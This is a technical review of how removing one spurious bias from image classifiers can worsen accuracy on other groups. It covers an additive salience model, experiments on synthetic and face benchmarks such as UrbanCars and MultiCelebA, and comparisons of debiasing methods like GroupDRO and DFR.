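In the earlier example of bird pictures, the background and the copyright tag are biases that each agree with the class 95% of the time. Here we assume the bird itself indicates the right class in 90% of the pictures. The table shows the margin in each group. The first letter of a group's name refers to the background and the second to the tag. The accuracies in brackets also include the 10% of pictures in which the bird indicates the wrong class.

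| Biases removed | GG | GC | CG | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.09 (100%) | +2.20 (90%) | +2.20 (90%) | −3.69 (0%) |
| Tag | +5.14 (100%) | +5.14 (100%) | −0.75 (0%) | −0.75 (0%) |
| Tag and background | +2.20 (90%) | +2.20 (90%) | +2.20 (90%) | +2.20 (90%) |

A CG picture has an unusual background and the usual tag. With both biases in place, the background's −2.94 and the tag's +2.94 cancel, leaving a margin of +2.20 from the bird itself. Removing the tag lowers the margin to −0.75, so the classifier gets every picture in the group wrong. The margin in CC rises from −3.69 to −0.75, but the classifier still gets all of its pictures wrong. Removing the background as well gives a margin of +2.20 in all four groups.

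In this model, the weight on the background does not change when the tag is removed, although Li and colleagues speak of amplified reliance. The classifier makes more errors because the tag no longer offsets the misleading background.

### When a group gets worse

The group in which every remaining bias conflicts has the lowest margin. This margin equals the salience of the core minus the total salience of the remaining biases, so removing any bias raises it. Removing more biases therefore never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it may not raise it either. In the example, worst-group accuracy stays at zero until both biases are gone.

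A single group can get worse if the removed bias was guiding in that group. Its margin then falls by the salience $s_j$ of that bias, and its pictures turn from right to wrong exactly when

$$0 < M \le s_j.$$

CG meets this condition because 2.20 is less than 2.94. A more reliable core would prevent the loss. If the bird indicated the right class 99% of the time, its salience would be 4.60, and removing the tag would leave CG with a margin of +1.65. CC would have the same margin, so the model would classify every group correctly even with the background bias still present.

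In general, a model classifies every group correctly when the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the remaining biases. Removing the most salient biases first achieves this in the fewest steps. In one of Alavi's simulations, the core feature predicts the correct label 80% of the time, and three biases do so 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Removing only the strongest bias causes errors on images where the second strongest points to the wrong label. Removing the two strongest corrects every group, and the third can stay because its salience of 0.41 is well below the core feature's 1.39.

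In this model, balancing the training data with bias labels has the same effect as randomizing the attribute, because both make the attribute agree with the class half the time. This fits the UrbanCars result for GroupDRO with only background labels, where the object gap widened but the joint gap narrowed.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2021) had already shown how removing a spurious feature changes accuracy across groups in linear regression. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the work, accuracy could rise in some groups and fall in others. Alavi adds an exact condition for each group in a classification task.

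### What the rule takes for granted

The rule applies when the classes are equally common. If one class is more common, the classifier also learns to favour it, which lowers every margin in the rarer class. In a dataset with 21% waterbirds, for example, this lowers the waterbirds' margins by about 1.3.

It also assumes that the biases are independent within each class, because the sum would otherwise count shared evidence twice. If the tag and the background always agreed, together they would contribute 2.94 instead of 5.89. Removing the tag would leave the margin in CC unchanged at −0.75, because the background would still contribute the full 2.94.

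The rule assumes that removal is complete and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. If only half of the training images get a random tag, the tag still agrees with the class in 72.5% of all training images and keeps a salience of about 0.97. The margin in CG would then be about +0.22, so the predicted errors would not appear there, while the margin in CC would remain at about −1.72. In Alavi's simulations, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred when every training image was edited, but only 35% when half were. Many debiasing methods reduce a bias only partly, so the sizes of their losses may not match the rule's predictions.

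The rule about the worst group also depends on removing the bias completely. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compares debiasing methods on UrbanCars using fixed features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Most of the methods had lower worst-group accuracy than an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. This does not contradict the rule, because applying a debiasing method may not remove the bias completely.

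Alavi derives the same additive rule for a second setting, in which the core feature and the remaining biases predict the label correctly in every training image and training continues for a very long time. In this setting, salience is the square of a feature's magnitude and does not depend on how often the feature predicts the label correctly. A conspicuous bias therefore has greater salience than a faint one, even when both are equally reliable. Neither setting describes a deep network exactly, so experiments are needed to test whether such networks follow the rule.

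### Cats and dogs with four biases

Alavi's first test with deep networks used cat and dog pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. A program drew four biases onto them: a black or white patch in one corner, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each bias matched the class in 95% of the 8,000 training images. The program could draw any combination on any picture, so all 16 test groups used the same 2,000 original pictures.

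A ResNet-18, a small image network, learned almost nothing about the animals from ordinary training. Its accuracy was 99.2% in distribution and zero on the worst group. Alavi then trained networks with every possible set of biases removed, five times for each set. Comparing each network, group by group, with one that had one more bias removed gives 512 changes in accuracy.

Of these changes, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of the significant ones were in the direction that the rule predicts. When the removed bias had been guiding and another bias still conflicted, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Alavi also predicted the accuracy of groups with several conflicting biases to within about one point on average, by measuring how much each conflict on its own changed the network's output for each picture and adding up the changes.

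Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.1%, 0.7% and 6.3% after one, two and three biases were removed, and reached 70.9% after all four were removed. That is close to the 73% in-distribution accuracy that the same networks achieved from the animals alone. Worst-group accuracy fell significantly at two of the 32 steps, each time by less than a percentage point from a level near zero. The worst group's average margin rose at every step.

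One prediction failed. Groups whose conflicting biases were already gone lost 8.5 points on average when a guiding bias was removed, although the rule predicts no change because every remaining term in the sum is positive. The loss averaged 24.5 points when the removed bias was the last one and 1.8 points otherwise.

The prediction probably fails because it assumes that the core always indicates the right class. These networks can recognize only about 73% of the animals without help, and the remaining biases had been supplying the right answer for many of the others. Similarly, in the bird example, accuracy in GG falls from 100% to 90% when the last bias is removed, because nothing is left to correct the pictures whose core is misleading. The additive idea still holds, but removing a bias will probably reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images if the target is hard to recognize.

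The experiment also showed that a bias's frequency is a poor guide to how much a network uses it, so setting two biases to 95% does not necessarily make them equally harmful. All four biases were equally reliable, but the patch and the border changed the network's output about twice as much as the tint and the stripes. One of the five ordinary networks hardly used the stripes at all. Alavi had originally planned a stronger tint and stronger stripes, but the order of the four biases then varied from run to run, so the final settings came from a preliminary comparison.

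With four biases, methods that rely on bias labels lack examples to learn from, because a training set of 8,000 pictures will usually contain none in which all four conflict. GroupDRO reached 34.4% in its worst group, DFR 43.6% and JTT 0.2%. Even when all four biases were removed exactly, retraining just the last layer gave only 19.0%, because the rest of the network had never learned to recognize the animals.

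Alavi then added four more biases and removed only the original four. Accuracy on images that conflicted only with the new biases fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on average. Of the 15 such groups, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. The other four groups each had just one conflicting bias, which the three remaining guiding biases could outweigh.

Counting changed predictions, the measure that Alavi used for swapped backgrounds in UrbanCars, can miss a bias when the classifier can rely on several others. In the version with eight biases, giving any one of them a random value changed at most 1.3% of an ordinary network's predictions, since the other seven still indicated the same class. A search based on changed predictions found no biases at all in three of the five runs, while a search based on changes in the margin found all eight in every run.

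### Birds with a watermark

The second test used composited photographs, made like those in Waterbirds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images, and a semi-transparent watermark reading "© PHOTOSTOCK" matched it in 90%. Alavi trained a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and averaged the results over five runs. The first letter again refers to the background and the second to the watermark.

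| Biases removed | GG | GC | CG | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 93.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.3 |

Removing the background bias lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images with a conflicting watermark. Removing the watermark bias lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images with a conflicting background. CC improved at every step. Comparing rows that differ by one removed bias gives 16 changes in accuracy, all in the predicted direction. Twelve were at least one percentage point and had the same sign in every run, and the other four were small losses.

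These results support the direction of the effect but not its size. When Alavi applied the rule to the measured saliences, the core outweighed both biases together, so the rule predicted no errors in any group. The errors that did occur came from less typical images, where the bird is presumably harder to recognize or the bias more prominent. The losses are also much smaller than those on the cat and dog images, where the core was weaker than any of the biases.

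The same pattern appeared in CLIP's image network, which is a different kind of network. Removing the background bias lowered its accuracy on images with a conflicting watermark from 98.4% to 94.8% after full training, and from 96.2% to 89.5% when only a new final layer was trained. All 32 average changes were in the predicted direction, although some were tiny.

Alavi also tested what happens when removing a bias damages the core feature, the bird. In 5% of the edited training images, the edit replaced the bird with one of the other class, but the label stayed the same. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background bias was removed, but only from 98.2% to 96.8% when both biases were removed. The network can use a remaining bias to fit the wrong labels, but it has to rely on the bird if no bias remains.

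Based on the linear model, Alavi expected a tolerance of 10% for such errors with one bias removed and 50% with both removed. Those figures were much too high because they were calculated for equally common classes, and only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. Correcting for the imbalance gives 3% and 21%, which fit the results well, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the results.

### Why a benchmark should report every group

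Summary figures can make a useful step look pointless or harmful. In the worked example, removing the tag leaves worst-group accuracy at zero and lowers both unbiased accuracy, from 70% to 50%, and in-distribution accuracy, from 98.8% to 95.0%. But then removing the background as well brings accuracy to 90% in every group, which would have been impossible with the tag bias still in place.

On the watermarked birds, worst-group accuracy can overstate the benefit of debiasing. It rises from 66.5% to 93.4% after training removes the background bias, even though accuracy falls on images with a conflicting watermark. The new classifier is therefore worse for someone whose pictures often have unusual watermarks but ordinary backgrounds.

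Alavi therefore recommends reporting results for every group. The three gaps in UrbanCars come close to this for two biases. Eight biases produce 256 groups, which is manageable when a program can redraw the same test images for each group. In a fixed collection of photographs, each added bias divides the test set into smaller groups.

### Composited images and faces

UrbanCars meets most of the model's assumptions by design, with equal classes, independent biases and exact swaps. The watermarked birds meet all of these except equal classes. Every test bird also appears in all four groups, so a difference between groups cannot come from one group having birds that are harder to recognize.

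Photographs of faces do not have these properties. In the CelebA hair-colour task, lipstick and gender are strongly correlated, so an image of a blond man usually conflicts with both the gender correlation and the lipstick correlation. The Whac-A-Mole effect would harm images that conflict with only one of them, and these are comparatively scarce.

Because the biases are dependent, whether removing one also removes another depends on the method. Suppose that lipstick is related to hair colour only through gender. Balancing the numbers of men and women within each hair colour would remove the lipstick bias too, but changing the apparent gender in each photograph at random, without touching the lipstick, would not. The biases in UrbanCars are independent, which makes the two procedures equivalent, so an experiment on it cannot show how much the choice between them matters.

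Gender cannot be removed exactly, and an image generator that changes it may also change the hair, which is the target in this task. The errors in the 5% experiment were of this kind, and they did the most harm when another bias remained. Each photographed person also belongs to only one group, so blond men may be harder to classify than blond women for reasons unrelated to a learned bias, such as lighting or hair length.

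These problems come from the kind of bias, not from the use of real faces. Delzer and Bender used CelebA photographs with a watermark as the bias and smiling as the target, and found that models relied almost exclusively on the watermark. A designer can add such a mark independently of everything else in the picture and remove it without changing the face. Two added marks would therefore be enough to test the additive rule on real faces. When the bias is gender, age or make-up, researchers have to compare groups of different people.

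## How a multi-bias benchmark is built from face photographs

CelebA, which supplies the photographs for the hair-colour task, is one of the most widely used photograph collections in debiasing research. It contains about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, each labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. *Attention IoU* (2025) notes that some attributes, such as a big nose or a slightly open mouth, concern one part of the face, while others, such as "male" and "heavy makeup", concern the whole face. Researchers can pick one attribute as the target and others as biases, so a new benchmark needs no new labels.

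The most common choice is still blond hair as the target and gender as the only bias, as in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examines seven possible biases for blond hair, including gender, heavy makeup and pale skin, but it forms groups for each attribute separately, so it is not a multi-bias test. Its gender test puts blond men with and without makeup in the same group, although only those without makeup conflict with both the gender and makeup correlations.

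Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023) introduced MultiCelebA in *Removing Multiple Biases through the Lens of Multi-task Learning* to combine biases in real photographs, because they thought Multi-Color MNIST was too artificial to show how methods would perform in the real world. Their 2024 paper extended this criticism to UrbanCars and argued that the methods designed alongside the two datasets were suited only to synthetic images. Last Layer Ensemble, for example, cannot change a person's age by cutting and pasting parts of an image.

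### Testing which attribute a network learns

The target in MultiCelebA is whether a person has high cheekbones. The biases are gender and age, which CelebA records as "young" or not young (called "old" below). In the training set, most people with high cheekbones are young women, and most people with low cheekbones are old men.

Such a correlation does no harm if the network finds cheekbones easier to learn than gender or age. This was why Li and colleagues had objected to benchmarks with unchecked attributes. For MultiCelebA, Kim and colleagues ran such a check, with a procedure from Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* The procedure takes its name and its idea from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test of how people switch between rules for sorting cards. It has three steps:

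1. Train a network only on pictures in which all the attributes agree. For MultiCelebA, these are young women with high cheekbones and old men with low cheekbones. Gender, age or cheekbones alone would be enough to separate the two classes perfectly.
2. Test the network on pictures with every combination of attributes, giving each combination the same weight.
3. Score the same predictions once for each attribute, treating that attribute as the right answer.

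With $K$ attributes that each have $L$ values, the score for attribute $k$ is

$$a_k = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{v} P\big(f(x_v) = v_k\big),$$

where the sum runs over all combinations of values $v$, $v_k$ is the value of attribute $k$ in that combination, $x_v$ is a picture with the combination and $f(x_v)$ is the network's prediction. MultiCelebA has three attributes with two values each, so there are eight combinations. A network that has learned only gender scores 100% for gender and 50% for both age and cheekbones. One that goes by the majority of the three attributes scores 75% for each. No network can score above 75% for all three, because the attributes disagree in six of the eight combinations.

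Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet18 in this way and found higher scores for gender and age than for cheekbones. In their 2023 paper, they also report that an ordinarily trained network relies on gender first and then on age. Scimeca and colleagues had found the same order in UTKFace, another collection of 33,488 face photographs. All three kinds of network they tested relied on ethnicity more than gender and on gender more than age. When ethnicity was no longer among the choices, the networks relied most on gender. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this order to the simplicity of the attributes. More settings of a network's parameters correspond to a rule with a short description than to a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple rule.

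This largely answers the objection for gender and age. The check uses only training pictures that fit the biases, whereas MultiCelebA includes some exceptions. But a model trained on MultiCelebA in the ordinary way also relies on the biases. Its accuracy is 19% on photographs that conflict with both, compared with 50% for guessing.

The procedure can only rank attributes that have labels. On UTKFace, none of the three labelled attributes fully accounted for the networks' predictions, and Scimeca and colleagues suspected that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. In MultiCelebA, a high score for gender could likewise come partly from lipstick or hair length.

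### Real faces in chosen proportions

Kim and colleagues then selected 66,952 photographs, about 41% of CelebA's training set. The first letter of each group's name refers to gender and the second to age.

| Group | High cheekbones | Low cheekbones | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 44,582 young women | 16,220 old men | 60,802 | 90.81% |
| GC | 2,200 old women | 800 young men | 3,000 | 4.48% |
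| CG | 2,200 young men | 800 old women | 3,000 | 4.48% |
| CC | 110 old men | 40 young women | 150 | 0.22% |
| All | 49,092 | 17,860 | 66,952 | 100% |

In both columns, each additional conflict makes the group about 20 times smaller. This is what happens when two biases of equal strength are independent within each class. Among people with high cheekbones, women make up 95.3% of the young and 95.2% of the old, so age gives practically no further information about gender. The size of the smallest group confirms it. The high-cheekbone class has 2,310 men and 2,310 old people, and if the two attributes were independent, the expected number of old men would be

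$$49{,}092 \times \left(\frac{2{,}310}{49{,}092}\right)^2 \approx 108.7.$$

The actual number is 110. For young women with low cheekbones, the expected number is 39.5 and the actual number is 40. Photographs as collected would be very unlikely to match this closely by chance, especially in such round numbers. The faces are real, but the designers chose how often the three attributes occur together, much as in UrbanCars. *FaceX* (2024) does the same for a single bias, selecting CelebA photographs so that 99% of the women wear lipstick and 99% of the men do not.

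In MultiCelebA, gender and age are independent within each class but not in the dataset as a whole, where they are more closely linked than in the original CelebA. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) reports that in unaltered CelebA, women make up 39.5% of the old and men 31.6% of the young. The corresponding figures in MultiCelebA are 15.5% and 6.3%. The link arises because both attributes are correlated with the class label, cheekbones. The additive rule from the linear model requires independence only within each class, so the labelled attributes in MultiCelebA meet that assumption.

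The training photographs do not meet the assumption of equal classes. High cheekbones occur in 73% of them, compared with about 46% of CelebA as a whole, according to counts from Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets. In the linear model, an imbalance of this size would lower every margin in the class without high cheekbones by about 1.0, roughly a third of the effect of one bias. The imbalance is the same in all four groups, so a photograph's group does not help predict its class. When scoring a group, Kim and colleagues average the accuracies of the two classes, which keeps the larger class from dominating the score.

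The smallest groups contain few photographs, although the 150 CC photographs outnumber the 20 in UrbanCars. SUBG keeps 40 photographs from each of the eight combinations of class and attributes, or 320 in all. Balancing the same combinations by repetition would require showing each photograph of a young woman with low cheekbones about 1,100 times as often as each photograph of a young woman with high cheekbones.

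The selection fixes the proportions of only three of the 40 labels. If the 40 young women with low cheekbones happen to share a hairstyle, pose or kind of lighting, that shared feature becomes part of the training signal for that group.

### A third and a fourth bias

Kim and colleagues also test on three and four biases, adding a slightly open mouth as the third and smiling as the fourth. They use these only for evaluation and train the methods in the two-bias setting, with labels for gender and age but not for the mouth or the smile. The extended tests therefore measure whether a method that handles two labeled biases also handles unlabeled ones. The accuracy of ordinary training falls from 19% when both original biases conflict to 11% when three do and 6% when all four do.

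A new bias has to meet two conditions:

- It correlates with the target, as all the others do.
- It does not duplicate an existing bias, so the two must have different labels in at least some training photographs.

The first condition is strict because Kim and colleagues count an attribute as a bias only when most examples of one class have one value and most examples of the other class have a different value. They concluded that CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, was unsuitable as a multi-bias benchmark under this definition. By their counts, 21% of the toxic comments mention a religion, compared with 7% of the others. Mentions of religion are clearly associated with toxicity, but they don't count as a bias because most comments in both classes contain none. The same is true of mentions of gender and race.

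The second condition is much weaker, since a single exception would satisfy it. Lipstick could qualify as a bias alongside gender even if the two almost always coincided, but then hardly any photographs would have one bias that conflicts and one that does not. In practice, a useful bias needs enough photographs in every combination with the existing biases.

This rules out many of the 40 attributes. *Attention IoU* cites earlier work in which 13 of them were extremely unbalanced between men and women, and pairing any of these with gender would leave some combinations with almost no photographs. An open mouth and a smile are more practical choices, because each occurs in about 48% of CelebA's photographs. They are less convincing as biases, because Kim and colleagues report the check on what a network learns only for gender and age, and because a smile lifts the cheeks and so may be part of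 what makes cheekbones look high. The lower scores with three and four biases could partly reflect faces whose cheekbones are harder to judge.

Kim and colleagues stopped at four biases. They had difficulty finding more than five suitable attributes in any existing collection of natural images, including CelebA. They also found that adding biases often left some groups empty. This is most serious in the test data, because accuracy can't be measured for a group with no photographs. CelebA's test set has about 20,000 photographs. Four biases and two classes divide them into 32 groups, and a fifth bias would make 64, with the photographs spread very unevenly among them. Alavi's cat and dog pictures did not have this problem, because a program drew the biases onto them.

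Training sets reach the limit even sooner. If the designers had made the third bias as strong as the first two and independent of them, about seven of the 66,952 photographs would conflict with all three. A fourth such bias would reduce the expected number to 0.3. Computing time is a much smaller obstacle. Kim and colleagues' method took 67 seconds for one pass through the training data with two biases and 113 seconds with four, although the number of groups rose from four to 16.

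### Other face benchmarks and the uptake of MultiCelebA

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) combines CelebA's attributes differently, with smiling as the target and gender and age as the biases. In the training data, smiling is correlated with being young and female, and a neutral expression with being old and male. The design is close to that of MultiCelebA, except that smiling was a fourth bias there and is the target here. Ordinary training reached 96.6% in-distribution accuracy but 46.9% in the worst group.

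Seo and colleagues also checked their biases, but with a different method. A vision-language model listed keywords for each picture, and a statistical test picked out the keywords that gave the most information about the class. The top two were "female" and "young" for smiling faces and "male" and "middle-aged" for the others. This confirms that the correlations are visible in the pictures, but not that a network learns them before it learns to recognize a smile, which the procedure of Scimeca and colleagues tests. The low worst-group accuracy still suggests that gender or age interferes.

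*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) uses gender itself as the target, and lipstick and heavy makeup as the biases. The two biases presumably overlap a lot, since people who wear heavy makeup tend to wear lipstick too. This makes it hard to tell which one a classifier relies on, but it is closer to how such attributes occur in ordinary photographs than the independent biases in MultiCelebA. Dwivedi and colleagues argue that scoring biases one at a time can miss their joint influence, so they also use a measure that considers every combination of bias attributes with each class.

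Kim and colleagues presented MultiCelebA in July 2024 at ICML, a major machine learning conference, but few if any other groups seem to have used it since. Seo and colleagues took their version of CelebA from Sebra, a debiasing method that Kappiyath and colleagues published in 2025, and Dwivedi and colleagues chose their own attributes. The smiling task has been more widely used, by at least two teams.

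The known scores on MultiCelebA therefore come from researchers who were also proposing their own methods. There appears to be no independent rerun like Alavi's for UrbanCars, which would be useful because the results depend on more than the photographs. ERM's accuracy on CC fell from 30% in the 2023 paper to 19% in the 2024 paper with the same training counts, probably because the later paper no longer tuned ERM's settings to favour the worst group.

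## The same methods on faces, cars and digits

Kim and colleagues published MultiCelebA together with their own debiasing method. In 2024 they tested that method and older ones on real faces (MultiCelebA), composited cars (UrbanCars) and coloured digits (Multi-Color MNIST). The methods rank in much the same order on faces and cars, but in a different order on digits. However, the three tests also differ in ways unrelated to whether the images are real.

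### Weighting groups that conflict

The method needs bias labels and uses the four groups GG, GC, CG and CC. Each group contains both people with high cheekbones and people with low ones, so the task is the same in all four. Learning to use cheekbones lowers the network's loss in every group, while learning to use gender lowers it in GG and GC but raises it in CG and CC. Kim and colleagues therefore treat a conflict between groups as a sign that the network is using a shortcut.

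An image is guiding for a bias if its value for that attribute is the most common one in the image's class. Grouping images by whether they are guiding for each of $D$ biases gives $2^D$ groups, regardless of the number of classes. Multi-Color MNIST therefore has four groups under this scheme, whereas GroupDRO had 40 because it also separates the ten digits.

Let $L_g$ be the average loss in group $g$ and $w_g$ the group's weight, where the weights are positive and sum to one. At each step the method adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the weighted sum

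$$\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta).$$

At regular intervals (every tenth step on MultiCelebA) it also adjusts the weights, this time to reduce

$$\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta) + \lambda \Big\| \sum_g w_g \nabla_\theta L_g(\theta) \Big\|^2.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L_g$ is the direction in which a change of parameters raises the loss of group $g$ fastest. If the weighted gradients cancel out, no small change can lower every group's loss at once, and the point is called Pareto-stationary. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality, where no group's loss can fall without another's rising. The factor $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows with each adjustment while the gradients do not cancel, so the second term becomes more important during training. Kim and colleagues adapted this term from Désidéri's 2012 algorithm for problems with several objectives.

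This term gives more weight to the group whose loss changes more slowly. Suppose that a model has a single parameter, and that increasing it raises the loss of GG at a rate of 4 and lowers the loss of CC at a rate of 1. The weighted gradients cancel when GG has a weight of 0.2 and CC a weight of 0.8, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. A network that has memorized its few CC pictures has a low and nearly flat training loss on them, so this term gives CC more weight. The first term does too, because putting more weight on the smallest losses reduces the weighted sum.

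GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with a high training loss. Kim and colleagues tracked these weights on MultiCelebA and found that the weight on the CC faces fell because the network soon fitted the few CC examples. A strong penalty on large parameters had prevented this kind of memorization in the single-bias experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, but Kim and colleagues report that it did not work as intended with several biases.

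They argue that their method tends towards the solution that minimizes the worst group's loss. This depends on the network memorizing the rarest group. Without memorization, the first term would move weight away from whichever group was doing badly.

### Scores on MultiCelebA

The 2024 results below are averages over three runs. The first letter of each group refers to gender and the second to age.

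| Method | Bias labels in training | In-distribution accuracy | GG | GC | CG | CC | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 97.0 | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 | 63.8 |
| LfF | no | 81.9 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 75.8 |
| JTT | no | 78.7 | 76.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| DebiAN | no | 66.8 | 64.4 | 63.6 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 55.8 |
| Upsampling | yes | 82.6 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 78.3 |
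| Upweighting | yes | 83.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| GroupDRO | yes | 83.5 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| SUBG | yes | 80.3 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| LISA | yes | 84.5 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| DFR | yes | 85.5 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 62.5 |
| Multi-objective method | yes | 84.3 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.9 |

ERM's reported unbiased accuracy of 63.8% appears to be a mistake, since its four group scores average 66.2%. The other unbiased accuracies are within about a point of their group averages.

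ERM relies on gender much more than on age. Its accuracy is 89.2% when only age conflicts and 58.2% when only gender does. The methods with bias labels, apart from DFR, score between about 75% and 85% in every group, which may be close to what these networks can learn about cheekbones without other cues. On guiding faces they score 15 to 21 points below ERM. GroupDRO's in-distribution accuracy is 13.5 points below ERM's on faces but 6.0 points below it on UrbanCars. The larger gap on faces fits the additive model, in which a network relies on the biases even for guiding pictures when the core feature is weak.

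Upweighting, one of the simplest methods, scores 78.7% on CC, compared with 74.6% for GroupDRO. Upweighting's scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over three runs, so this lead is uncertain, as is the size of the multi-objective method's lead over upweighting on CC. The multi-objective method's lead over LISA in unbiased accuracy, 82.9% against 80.9%, is more certain because both figures had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points.

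Among the methods trained without bias labels, JTT shows a mild Whac-A-Mole effect. With ERM, accuracy is 40.0 points lower on faces with a conflicting gender than on GG faces, and 9.0 points lower on faces with a conflicting age. JTT reduces the gender gap to 11.0 points but increases the age gap to 15.3. Kim and colleagues conclude from DebiAN's scores that it partly removes the age bias but keeps the gender bias. However, DebiAN's in-distribution accuracy had a standard deviation of 34.1 points, so the runs varied too much for the averages to be informative.

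Kim and colleagues take DFR's low scores as evidence that ordinary training produces inadequate features when there are several biases. But DFR refitted the network's last layer on a balanced subset of the training set, presumably about 320 faces that the network had already seen. On UrbanCars, DFR's CC score doubled in a later experiment that used pictures the network had not seen, so reusing training images may also explain the low score on faces.

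Kim and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. With fixed, equal weights for the four groups, unbiased accuracy was 79.2%, about the same as with upweighting. Adjusting the weights with only the first term lowered it to 77.3%, while using only the gradient term, which makes the gradients cancel, raised it to 82.3%. Using both terms gave 82.9%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the gradient term.

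The evidence for the grouping scheme is less clear. When the method separated the classes, as GroupDRO does, its unbiased accuracy was 79.2%. But these results, including most of the standard deviations, are almost identical to those for fixed, equal weights, so the paper may have reported one experiment twice. The new groups did not help other methods much either, raising GroupDRO's unbiased accuracy from 78.4% to 78.8% and lowering SUBG's from 77.7% to 73.3%.

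The interval between weight adjustments changes the balance of accuracy between groups but barely changes the average. Lengthening it from one step to 30 raised accuracy on CC from 80.8% to 85.0% and lowered it on GG from 84.2% to 79.3%, while unbiased accuracy stayed close to 83%. A four-point difference on CC can come from this setting alone.

### Biases without labels

The three-bias and four-bias versions of MultiCelebA test the same models, which had labels for gender and age only. CCC contains faces that conflict with the gender, age and open-mouth biases, and CCCC contains faces that also conflict with the smile bias.

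| Method | CC | CCC | CCCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.0 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| GroupDRO | 74.6 | 61.4 | 29.6 |
| Multi-objective method | 82.6 | 70.0 | 43.1 |

The multi-objective method stayed ahead, and its lead over GroupDRO grew from 8.0 to 13.5 points. On CCC, the next best method was SUBG with 65.8%, followed by upweighting with 63.4%. LfF, which trained without bias labels, reached 60.1%, nearly matching GroupDRO.

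Kim and colleagues cite the results with three biases as evidence that their method scales beyond two. It does better than the alternatives, but its 43.1% accuracy on CCCC is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. On those faces, the mouth and the smile apparently influence the network's prediction more than the cheekbones do.

Four biases divide the test set into 16 groups, but the paper reports only the accuracy on CCCC and the average over all groups. That average is 65.8% for the multi-objective method, 62.3% for GroupDRO and 59.0% for ERM. A Whac-A-Mole effect would appear in the other groups, for example as lower accuracy on faces that are guiding for gender and age but conflicting for the mouth and the smile. The published figures therefore do not show whether removing the two labelled biases made the other two more harmful.

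### Three benchmarks side by side

The table compares accuracy on CC. The car scores for LfF and DebiAN, which Kim and colleagues left out, come from the original UrbanCars paper.

| Method | Faces (MultiCelebA) | Cars (UrbanCars) | Digits (Multi-Color MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| ERM | 19.0 | 28.4 | 20.8 |
| LfF | 71.5 | 34.0 | 5.1 |
| DebiAN | 45.5 | 29.0 | 16.0 |
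| Upsampling | 75.6 | 76.0 | 42.0 |
| Upweighting | 78.7 | 80.0 | 37.1 |
| GroupDRO | 74.6 | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| SUBG | 78.0 | 64.8 | – |
| LISA | 77.6 | 80.8 | – |
| DFR | 28.5 | 44.5 | – |
| Multi-objective method | 82.6 | 87.6 | 48.1 |

Five of the eight methods come in the same order on faces and cars, with the multi-objective method first, followed by upweighting, upsampling, GroupDRO and ERM. On digits, GroupDRO is first and upweighting is fourth. With SUBG, LISA and DFR included, the rank correlation between faces and cars is 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of the disagreement comes from SUBG, which trained on 320 faces but only about 80 car images. So for methods that use bias labels, results on the composited cars are a fairly good guide to results on the real faces, although eight methods are a small sample and some of the differences are within the variation between runs.

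LfF's results relative to ERM vary much more between benchmarks. Its unbiased accuracy is higher than ERM's on faces (75.8% against 63.8%) but far lower on digits (52.0% against 74.2%). However, the two digits scores come from different sources. Kim and colleagues copied LfF's score from Li and colleagues, but they don't list ERM's score as copied. Li and colleagues' own ERM model reached only 57.4%, which puts LfF 5.4 points behind instead of 22.2. De Moura Matos and colleagues got a similar ERM score, 58.2%, in 2026. The 74.2% ERM score also reverses the result for DebiAN, which beat ERM by 14.6 points in its original paper but scores lower than ERM in the 2024 comparison.

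Most of the difference between the two ERM scores comes from digits with a conflicting left colour, where accuracy was 27.5% in the original paper and 79.5% in 2024. Both experiments used the same proportions of guiding and conflicting images. Training choices can therefore change ERM's accuracy more than most debiasing methods do on this benchmark.

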